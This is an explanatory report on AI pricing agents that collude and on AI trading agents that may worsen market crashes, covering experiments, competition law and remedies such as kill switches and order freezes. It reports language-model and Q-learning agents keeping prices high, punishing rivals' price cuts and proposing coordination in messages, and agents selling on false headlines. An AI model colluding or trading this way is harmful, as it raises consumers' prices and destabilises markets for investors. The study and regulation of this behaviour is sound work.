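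A second pilot let five sellers chat in an auction where the competitive price was $90. Four of the five sessions were trading between $86.68 and $90.50 when the test began, so chatting did not reliably raise prices. Prices then stayed where they were even after the researchers erased the sellers' memories, because the sellers could still read the public record of trades and match it.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

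All these experiments measure high prices, but collusion also requires that sellers would punish a rival that undercuts them. Tran and Yu test for this punishment directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, an audit published in October 2026.

Suppose two agents both charge $1.81. The researchers save the market's full state, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers the models will use. They then make a copy, set one agent's next price in it 10% lower, at $1.63, and let both versions run. Because everything else starts out identical, the researchers can attribute lasting differences between the two versions to the price cut. Language models can still produce different outputs from identical starting points, so the researchers average over many tests.

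In the original market, the rival still charges $1.81 in the next round. If it charges $1.63 in the copy, it has matched a $0.18 cut in full, a response of 1. If it charges $1.75, it has cut its price by only $0.06, a response of 0.33.

A seller that cares only about its current profit will lower its price somewhat when a competitor becomes cheaper, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. A response above zero therefore isn't enough to show punishment. In this market, such a seller follows 29 to 44% of a cut, or 5 to 8 cents here. The rival that drops to $1.75 may just be competing, but a drop to $1.63 is larger than concern for current profit would explain.

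The audit also checks whether cutting the price is profitable. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about $32.80 a round when both charge $1.81, and a seller that cuts to $1.63 earns $36.70 in that round. If it then returns to $1.81 and its rival never reacts, it ends up $3.90 better off than if it had not cut. If the rival charges $1.63 in the following round, the first seller earns only $23.00 that round and ends up $5.90 worse off. A seller that expects that response has a reason not to cut.

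Tran and Yu add three checks. They run agents that can't collude, such as agents told that only the current round counts, to see what prices arise without any strategy. They multiply all prices by ten, as if the currency had changed, to see whether sellers adjust, as they would with a real strategy, or stick to a particular number. They also run agents known to punish, to confirm that the audit detects them.

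### Two pairs with the same price

Q-learners met the test for collusion in the pricing game. When a seller cut its price, they responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. This confirms what Calvano and colleagues found.

The results for language models depended on the rival they had trained against. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, at first charged far more than a monopolist would, with an index of 13.1, and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. After training against copies of itself, it charged its cost plus a fixed markup, close to the competitive price, regardless of what its rival did.

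The researchers then trained one version against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. Two copies of either version charged twice their cost when they competed with each other. Profits were almost the same for the two versions, at 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive level.

Only the second pair of agents formed a cartel. In the first pair, neither agent reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the seller that made the cut gained 39% of a round's competitive profit. These agents had learned to avoid price cuts as if a rival would punish them, but had not learned to punish a rival's cut. In the second pair, each agent matched the cut in full, and the seller that made it lost 18%. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the two pairs, which is the best reason not to treat high prices as proof of collusion.

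The second pair's cartel was fragile. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and collusion of this kind appeared in only four of nine training runs, narrowly in two of them. None of the language models learned without help to wage a price war, a deep cut that would have deterred the rival that kept undercutting. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

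Of nine pricing agents built on language models that had received instructions but no training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. The other models often settled on a particular number, and multiplying currency amounts by ten changed most of their indices.

The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their behavior. Several open models wrote about price wars but never started one. In a separate trading market, agents running on Qwen3-8B could send each other a message each round. Between 79% and 84% of their messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no agent punished a rival for not cooperating.

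Statistical evidence can mislead too. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as a sign of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish a rival.

The audit forces a price cut for only one round, so it could miss sellers that tolerate a single cut but punish repeated ones. The trained models were also small, and GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that stronger models might punish more. But a smaller model at the same reasoning effort did not, so more reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour. The sample is too small to establish whether stronger models punish more.

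### Traders that hold back

Traders with private information can also collude. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth more than its price. The more each buys, the faster the price rises and the less both earn on each share. In the standard model, each competing trader buys 0.71 units for every dollar of mispricing. If they colluded and bought only 0.53 each, their combined profit would be an eighth higher.

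In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that Q-learning traders hold back in this way for two reasons. When random trading by others is low, each trader holds back because its rival can infer from the price that it has bought too much and respond by trading more aggressively. When random trading is high, the traders hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order sometimes loses money by bad luck, and the program stops trying it even though it would make money on average.

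Tran and Yu confirmed the second explanation. Their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, but they never reacted when a rival traded more, and the rival profited. Traders that cared only about the current round held back even more. When there was little random trading, the traders did react to a rival that traded more, but trading more was still profitable. A regulator that punished the unresponsive traders for collusion would be punishing a learning error, though other traders would face less accurate prices whether the cause was collusion or error.

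### What competition law forbids

In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms may watch and follow each other and charge the same high price, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but it too lets each firm adapt independently to its competitors.

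It is illegal for people to agree to fix prices, even if software then sets them. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the EU's top court considered a less direct case, in which the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had told agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that an agency which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it distanced itself, for instance by objecting.

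Other powers are of limited use. The EU can act against unfairly high prices charged by one dominant firm, or by several that are jointly dominant, but such cases are hard to prove and authorities rarely bring them. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition, but in 1984 an appeals court overturned its order against makers of a petrol additive who had independently adopted practices that reduced competition.

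### RealPage, AB 325 and New York's law

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their leases and that it used the data to help them raise rents. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data it trains on must be at least 12 months old. The company also has to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

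The case depended on people who chose to share private information, so it is a poor precedent for two agents that only watch each other's public prices. Using the same pricing software doesn't by itself prove a violation. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade simply by each licensing the same software.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing software in every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing somebody to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes it easier to sue under California's antitrust law, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege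 facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

New York went further for rental housing. Since December 2025, it has barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several owners. A tenant doesn't have to prove a separate agreement between the landlords. San Francisco and Philadelphia had already banned the use of similar software to set rents.

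| Behaviour | US federal law | California's AB 325 | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners agree on prices and their agents carry this out | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Agents exchange messages about future prices | Illegal if a court infers an agreement | The same, with an easier start to a lawsuit | Probably illegal |
| Two shops buy the same agent, and its copies punish price cuts | Probably legal without an agreement | Probably legal without an agreement or coercion | Probably legal unless the owners know and cooperate |
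| Separate agents learn to punish price cuts | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| Agents charge too much by mistake | Legal | Legal | Legal, unless the firms are dominant |

New York's law would reach none of these unless the product was rented housing and the software combined several owners' data.

Courts would therefore find it easiest to act against agents that communicate. The traders that proposed cooperation each round would leave a damaging record, even though they never punished anyone, while the pair that enforced a high price without communicating would leave nothing a court could readily call an agreement. Courts would also have to decide whether software can agree on its owner's behalf. US contract law already allows this for purchases, so a firm would have trouble arguing that its agent can agree to buy goods but not to fix prices.

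### Four remedies

A ban on shared pricing software is comparatively easy to check, but what it covers depends on how "shared" is defined. Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents ran on the same model but were not part of a common pricing service. A ban limited to pricing services would miss agents that firms set up themselves, while one that extended to the underlying model would affect most firms, because there are only a few leading developers.

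A narrower ban on pooling competitors' private data seems easier to justify, since it leaves firms free to use any model. Keppo and colleagues found that the price increase fell from 22% to 7% when sellers had unequal data, and they see this as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. It supports the theory only loosely, because their experiment limited one seller's access to its rival's past prices, while RealPage collected private leases from many landlords. Hiding posted prices from sellers would also be impractical, because customers need to see them.

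Experiments give some support to requiring firms to use different pricing algorithms, but only for certain kinds of difference. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented lasting coordination, while pairing a large model with a small one did not. A regulator would have to know which differences matter and then tell some firms to use software they didn't want. Cahyono's main study gives another reason to doubt the requirement, although it didn't involve prices. When an agent running a different model replaced one of two colluding agents and rewards continued, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

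A developer that sells a pricing agent could test its behaviour directly before deployment by running copies against each other, forcing price cuts of several sizes and reporting how the copies respond. This needn't be expensive. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study, plus the use of a shared server.

These results may not carry over to real use. When the researchers added a reference price to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B copied it and stopped following the strategy they had learned. An agent that passes a test could therefore behave differently under a firm's own instructions. Regulators would also have to decide how much price matching to allow, since many shops openly promise to match competitors' prices. A sensible test would check whether an agent responds to a rival's price cut more strongly than a profit-seeking seller would, and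 strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable.

Judging agents by outcomes avoids questions about their strategy. Garra tried this by deducting from agents' profits a penalty that grew with how far and how long they had overcharged. The agents weren't told about the penalty and saw only their reduced profits. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the index fell from 0.57 to 0.08. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored reduced it only to 0.24. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that warnings are often insufficient. Each of Garra's figures comes from only seven runs.

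The penalty worked partly because the researcher knew the exact competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate it from costs and demand, and could penalise a shop that charges more because its cables are better. Deshpande and Jacobson's remedy requires similar knowledge. They brought prices close to the competitive level by making the two largest of five firms maximise current profit, given what the others had last produced.

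One alternative is to measure regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals kept theirs. When both cable shops charge $8, each has a regret of $4, the extra profit from dropping to $7. At the competitive price of $6, regret is zero. Investigators would still need to estimate demand, but they wouldn't need to read the agent's code or guess its motives. High regret can come from collusion or from a pricing mistake, so the measure is better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding a case.

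More competition may do as much as any of these. A third seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level pushed the prices of Garra's two agents below the new competitive level, and five patient agents raised prices by only 3%. Regulators can block mergers and help new sellers enter without a theory of how agents think. But adding sellers is hard in some markets, such as a town with two petrol stations.

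### When a high price is a mistake

Some high prices come from agents misreading the market. These mistakes tend to hurt the firm that makes them, which might be a reason for regulators to leave such prices alone. A firm would soon replace the untrained model that earned 13% of the competitive profit, and a competitor could win the firm's customers by charging less.

But a mistake can also be profitable if everyone makes it. The pair that had learned to expect punishment for cutting prices earned 50% more than under competition, although neither agent would have punished a cut. Their owners would see good profits and have no reason to investigate. If most shops use agents with the same habit, prices could stay high until somebody tries a lower one. Keppo and colleagues are right that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them.

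The right remedy still depends on the cause. A fine for collusion would be unfair to a firm whose agent made a mistake, and the firm wouldn't learn from it what to fix. Advising the firm to try a lower price might be enough, because it would gain from doing so. The same advice would fail against a cartel, where a seller that cuts its price loses money.

An authority that can't copy a real market could still use this difference by asking a firm to cut its price by 10% for a week in some towns and leave it unchanged in similar ones. If the firm's profit rises and its rivals barely react, the firm has a good reason to keep the lower price. If the rivals match the whole cut within hours and the firm loses money, the pattern deserves a closer look, even if no law yet clearly forbids it.

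## Whether trading agents make crashes worse, and whether trading halts stop them

Share prices can collapse within minutes, whereas a seller that overcharges harms its customers over months, which gives an authority time to investigate. Agents can cause a collapse without colluding if many of them sell at the same time. Researchers disagree about whether agents built on language models are more likely than people to do this, and about what would stop them.

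### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Studies of AI agents still use that day as their reference case, although no language models were involved. Most of what we know about the crash comes from an investigation by SEC and CFTC staff, who released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

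An investment manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect its shares against further falls. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the manager's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would sell 5,400, even though no new investor had appeared. Something like this happened in one 14-second stretch, when such firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

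Between 2:32 and 2:45, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion. According to the official findings, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), all longer-term sellers together sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers bought a net total of only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the share market, offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

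At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and prices began to rise. They kept rising even as the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts, which it finished doing at 2:51. This suggests that the shortage of buyers had contributed to the fall at least as much as the algorithm's selling.

Many individual shares took longer to recover. The sharp price moves had automatically paused market makers' systems, and some firms stopped trading altogether. With hardly any genuine offers left, a few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

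CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. But much of that volume came from fast traders dealing with each other. The algorithm accounted for roughly two fifths of the contracts that longer-term sellers sold before the pause.

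### Pauses for one share and for the whole market

The 2010 crash did not trigger the market-wide halts that US exchanges had introduced after the crash of 1987, because the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Regulators responded by adding pauses for individual shares. After a pilot scheme, the exchanges proposed the present mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, in April 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019).

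The mechanism keeps each share's price within a band around a reference price, which the Federal Register (2024) defines as the average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the band normally extends 5% either side for shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and 10% for most others. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life* explains that the exchanges still double the bands for the most liquid shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, but no longer double bands at the start of the day.

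With a reference price of $25, a 5% band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $23.75, trading in that share stops unless, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or sellers withdraw them. The LULD Plan, the exchanges' body that runs the mechanism, says the pause can last another five minutes if necessary.

| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
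|---|---|---|
| A share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That share | 5 minutes, possibly extended |
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | All US shares | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | All US shares | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | All US shares | Rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although prices kept falling for part of that month.

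Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Market makers then struggled to price funds that held paused shares, and several funds fell much further than the shares they owned. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts triggered by market moves of 5% and 7%, and abandoned them within a week. The two thresholds were so close that after the first halt investors rushed to sell before the second could lock them in.

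### Errors that don't average out

The 2010 algorithm followed a rule that anyone with access could have read. The concern with language models is that many agents will share habits that nobody chose. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

Each agent's trade can be split into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, part of the agent's buying responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price up toward $120. The rest responds to things such as a recent trend, the tone of the commentary or a shortage of cash. This second part can be sensible for the agent, but it is an error in pricing the share. These errors do less damage if they differ from one agent to the next.

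Suppose each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the agents' average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

To derive the formula, square the sum of the agents' errors and divide by N². The square contains N terms that are one agent's error squared, each averaging σ², and N(N − 1) terms that are the product of two different agents' errors, each averaging ρσ². The first part of the formula shrinks as more agents join, but the second part stays the same.

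Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors were unrelated | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 0.0100 |

By this measure, a million agents are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the researchers checked the formula only with groups of two to eight agents.

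The numbers come from seven models that each traded in 64 situations, which varied in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The errors of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, so trading agents built on models from several companies could still make much the same errors.

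This last result is weaker than it looks. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company, and a comparison based on so few could easily miss a real effect. The link with capability is statistically stronger, but the 21 pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them. Less capable models may also seem less alike just because their answers are more random.

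### The same agents with sound and false information

Correlated agents can still improve a market if they are right about what a stock is worth. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with a single stock, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 at two thirds. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, and replaced more and more of them with agents running on one of three models.

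The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. When agents did all the trading, the price was off by an average of about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and true value. So cautious trading isn't always good for a market, since correcting the price of an undervalued share requires somebody to buy it.

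The researchers then gave every agent false commentary in every round, saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. When the true value was $120, an agent that believed this would estimate it at $92 to $96 and sell at $100, when it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average error reached five to seven times the error in the market with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was the ordinary mixed kind, but with the false commentary only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did.

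The experiment shows how quickly agents can go from stabilising a market to harming it. It doesn't show that agents are more gullible than people, because no people took part, and few human traders would do well if every source they read repeated the same falsehood. It also doesn't test whether similarity between different models caused the damage, because each market used only one model at a time.

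### Four hundred agents in a falling market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for safeguards in 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven designs with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. One popular design takes over four minutes to reach a decision. These designs are research prototypes, so a regulated broker would have to add legally required controls before using them.

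To measure the harm the missing safeguards might cause, the researchers recorded how three models traded in various situations, then simulated a market of agents that behaved the same way. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall. When the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and DeepSeek V4 Flash was already losing money on its position, it sold in 89% of cases.

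In the simulation, a sell-off similar in size to that of 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. Adding 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek deepened the fall to 17.3%. The fall was 10.8% with agents that behaved like Gemini and 9.2% with agents that behaved like Luna. A broker's choice of model could therefore determine whether its customers make a crash worse. The people whose agents behaved like DeepSeek also ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares.

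| Largest average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Moderate sell-off | 2010-sized sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that stops an agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
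| Loss limit and freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze, a simple rule outside the model, blocks new orders from agents for ten minutes if the price drops unusually fast within a minute. The loss limit caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together they reduced the effect of a false headline to about 1% and removed the agents' effect on both sell-offs.

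The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on how it works. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at a set price. When the researchers gave agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed the price through other agents' thresholds, triggering more sales. Customers ask for stop-losses to be careful, so a well-meaning broker could easily build this danger into its service.

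### Why the exchange pause didn't begin

The exchange pause did not begin in any of 300 runs with a false headline, because the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes and the band moved down with the price. For example, if a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower edge of a 5% band is $91.96, so the price never reaches it.

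The real rule may work somewhat better because it changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, so the band follows the share price more slowly. In this example the share would reach its band after about three minutes, at roughly $94, and a pause would begin if sellers kept it there for 15 seconds. Wang and Saxena describe their band only as 5% around the five-minute average, so zero pauses in 300 runs may understate how often real exchanges would pause trading.

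In the 2010-sized sell-off, trading did pause, about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%. Each five-minute pause delays the agents' orders without cancelling them, so an agent sells afterwards unless something during the pause changes its decision.

Other assumptions make the crashes more likely than they would be in a large company's shares. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moved the simulated price by 2.6%, as it might in a thinly traded stock. All agents also took four minutes to decide. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, only 13% of false-headline runs with 400 agents ended in a crash, compared with all of them when the interval was the same for everyone. Faster models didn't help, though, and DeepSeek's agents deepened the 2010-sized fall to 35.9% when they decided every minute.

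The safeguards might also work less well in practice, because the simulated market always contained investors who bought when the price fell below the share's value, and the freeze didn't apply to them. In 2010 such buyers were scarce. If most of these buyers were agents, freezing them would remove the demand that the market needed.

### Experiments in which agents stay calm

Other experiments are more reassuring. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the crowd is herding.

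The researchers used four models, including two versions of Claude. On average, agents followed their own clue in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. Agents ignored the clue and always bought or always sold in 0 to 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in around 20%. When agents did ignore their clue, they traded against the crowd.

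The agents stayed independent partly because they were poor at learning from others. In one round, a series of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, which implied a 15.52% chance that the asset was worth 100. An agent with a bad clue reasoned that the asset was worth 30, because bad clues are wrong 30% of the time, and bought. If it had combined the clue with the price, it would have put the value at about 7 and sold.

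*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. The traded asset was always worth 14. With human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from that value, compared with about 5 for GPT-3.5 and under 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models still produced small bubbles, and so did one of three markets that mixed six models.

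del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans*, found agents less rational than this. They had groups of six agents on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts, as share prices partly do. The correct price was 60, but if all six expected 80, the price came out at about 79 and seemed to prove them right. The agents took a long time to correct such errors, much as people do, and their forecasting strategies varied less than people's.

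### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, because agents can act alike without herding. In one case in Hansen and Lee's experiment, every agent running on Claude 3.5 refused to trade at a price of 30 after a bad clue, because each had made the same calculation. Their decisions were independent by the experiment's definition, but a thousand such agents would have acted as a single agent. The paper leaves the effects of shared models to other research.

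Much of the remaining difference comes from the information the agents had. When traders have different clues, the market benefits if each relies on their own, because the errors partly cancel out. In the crash simulations, all or most agents saw the same falsehood, so their errors didn't cancel out. Henning's agents could calculate the value from a dividend and an interest rate, which protected them from rumours. A real company's value is much harder to calculate, and news affects it.

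Agents' instructions also affect whether they herd or make a crash worse. Hansen and Lee's agents almost never herded until the researchers told them when herding was profitable. In the version where it was often profitable, they then herded in 47% of decisions and earned about four times as much. A firm that trains agents to make money might therefore remove the independence that made them look safe. In Wang and Saxena's market, Luna's agents made a crash worse only after some of them were told to act as momentum traders, who sell when prices fall.

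Results also vary by model, and several of the calmer results come from older models. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. An unusual event that changed the meaning of a familiar signal could cause agents to make similar mistakes, but better models may make fewer of them.

The findings are compatible. Agents seem less likely than people to sell because others are selling, but more likely to all make the same mistake when they read the same thing. No study here compares current models with human traders who see identical false news, and none uses a live market. Until such studies exist, it is reasonable to expect fewer bubbles that grow from excitement alone, but not fewer sudden price falls.

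### Different models or different rules

If agents make similar decisions because they run on the same few models, one possible remedy is to spread them across more models. Economists call dependence on a few models a monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of identical plants. A regulator could limit each developer's share of trading agents, much as bank regulators limit a bank's exposure to one borrower.

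Kohli (2026) questions this remedy in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. He simulated agents that manage savings for many clients, using past returns of 20 large US companies. At the present concentration of chatbot use, the clients' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, and this would rise only to 3.5 if clients were spread evenly across developers. But dividing clients equally among ten developers changed the severity of mass selling by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

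His explanation is that opinions mostly move money between companies. An agent that dislikes one share sells it and buys another, so even widely held opinions put little pressure on the market as a whole. Mass selling comes from automatic rules that protect each client. One common rule sells some of a client's shares when prices become more volatile. If volatility rises to twice the rule's limit, a client with $10,000 in shares sells $5,000 of them. A million such clients sell $5 billion, whichever models they use.

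Varying these rules from client to client, for instance by setting different volatility limits, reduced mass selling by 52%. Spreading each sale over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on agents' total trading during market stress reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of 2020, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points without these measures and by 2.5 points with them.

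Kohli's result depends heavily on the assumption that agents follow fixed formulas and that their opinions can only adjust a long-term plan for how much to hold in shares. Wang and Saxena's agents were language models that could read a headline and sell everything, and did. In their market, the choice of model mattered. When the 400 agents were a mix of the three models, the 2010-sized fall was 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. That is close to the average of the three models' separate results, which suggests that mixing helped mainly by replacing some of the worst agents with better ones. After a false headline, the mixed market still crashed in every run.

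Kohli also finds one clear benefit from variety. When false information reached only one developer's clients, the market fell by 1.05% if that developer had 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it was one of ten with equal shares. When the false information reached every developer's clients, variety made no difference. Having more developers therefore protects against a faulty update or a hacked model, but not against a false story that everyone reads.

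The monoculture argument is right about the danger, but adding more model providers is a less convincing remedy. Ross and colleagues, who emphasise the danger most, doubt that it would remove the problem. Kohli's results don't independently confirm their view, because he took the correlation between models from their paper. He also worked alone and had no data on real agents' trades, so his percentages are best read as a ranking of remedies. The ranking seems plausible, since a rule that sells at a fixed threshold does the same thing whichever model the agent uses.

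Varying the rules would give two clients with the same savings and fear of loss different limits, so one would sell sooner than the other for reasons unrelated to her needs. An adviser who must act in each client's best interest might struggle to defend this after a crash. Slower sales are easier to justify, because a client who sells over several days usually gets a better price when everyone else is selling too. Kohli found that slower sales were most useful for rules that sell after a large loss, while varied limits worked best for rules based on volatility.

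### Who could stop every agent

None of these measures helps if a fault has already spread to many agents. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She didn't say who would operate it, and each possible operator has a serious weakness.

A developer could stop its model from answering requests. Agents that depend on the model would make no new decisions, but their existing orders would stay in the order book until a broker or exchange cancelled them. The developer would also cut off customers who use the model for other work, unless it could tell them apart from traders. It couldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded.

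Brokers with kill switches are better placed, at least where agents trade through separate accounts. But a broker that freezes its customers' agents while its competitors wait may leave those customers holding shares that others are selling. Brokers therefore need a common trigger, which a regulator or the exchanges would have to set.

An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and already does at the 7% threshold. It generally can't halt only the agents' trading, because it can't identify their orders. The SEC can suspend trading in all US shares for up to 90 days if the president doesn't object, but that power is suited to a national emergency. In Wang and Saxena's example of a false headline, prices began to fall after four minutes and recovered within minutes, probably before officials could have arranged a call.

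The stop would therefore have to be automatic, with people deciding when agents may resume. An automatic stop will sometimes trigger by mistake. In a calm simulated hour, the freeze on agents' orders began 0.6 times on average with DeepSeek's agents and 2.4 times with Gemini's, whose own purchases moved the price. A less sensitive setting lowered these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still worked well in the crashes. Interruptions this frequent might be tolerable for people saving for retirement, but not for a firm that trades all day.

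### Hedges and market makers

Stopping an agent can be dangerous if it has completed only half of a transaction. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares for a pension fund and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in their price. If the agent is stopped between the two trades and the market falls by 5%, the fund loses $50,000 that the futures would have covered. Firms that sell options have a larger problem, because they must keep adjusting their hedges as prices move, most of all in a crash. Some would hedge earlier in case of a stop, which would add to the selling before the stop begins.

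Other traders depend on market makers' offers. If an order book has offers to buy 400 shares at $10.00 and another 400 at every cent below, someone who sells 1,200 shares pushes the price down to $9.98. If a stop removes three quarters of the offers at each price, the same sale pushes the price down to $9.89. SPY lost three quarters of its buy orders in 2010 without any stop. The larger the share of offers that comes from agents, the more a stop aimed at agents would harm the people still trading.

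One answer is to exempt hedges and market making. The SEC did this in September 2008, when it temporarily banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) in the shares of about 800 financial companies. Trading in those shares still became more expensive, which suggests that exemptions preserve only part of a market's liquidity. Exemptions also give firms a reason to describe ordinary sales as hedges. A broker could check whether a sale is a hedge for a saver with one account, because it knows the saver's holdings, but could hardly do so for a fund that trades through six brokers.

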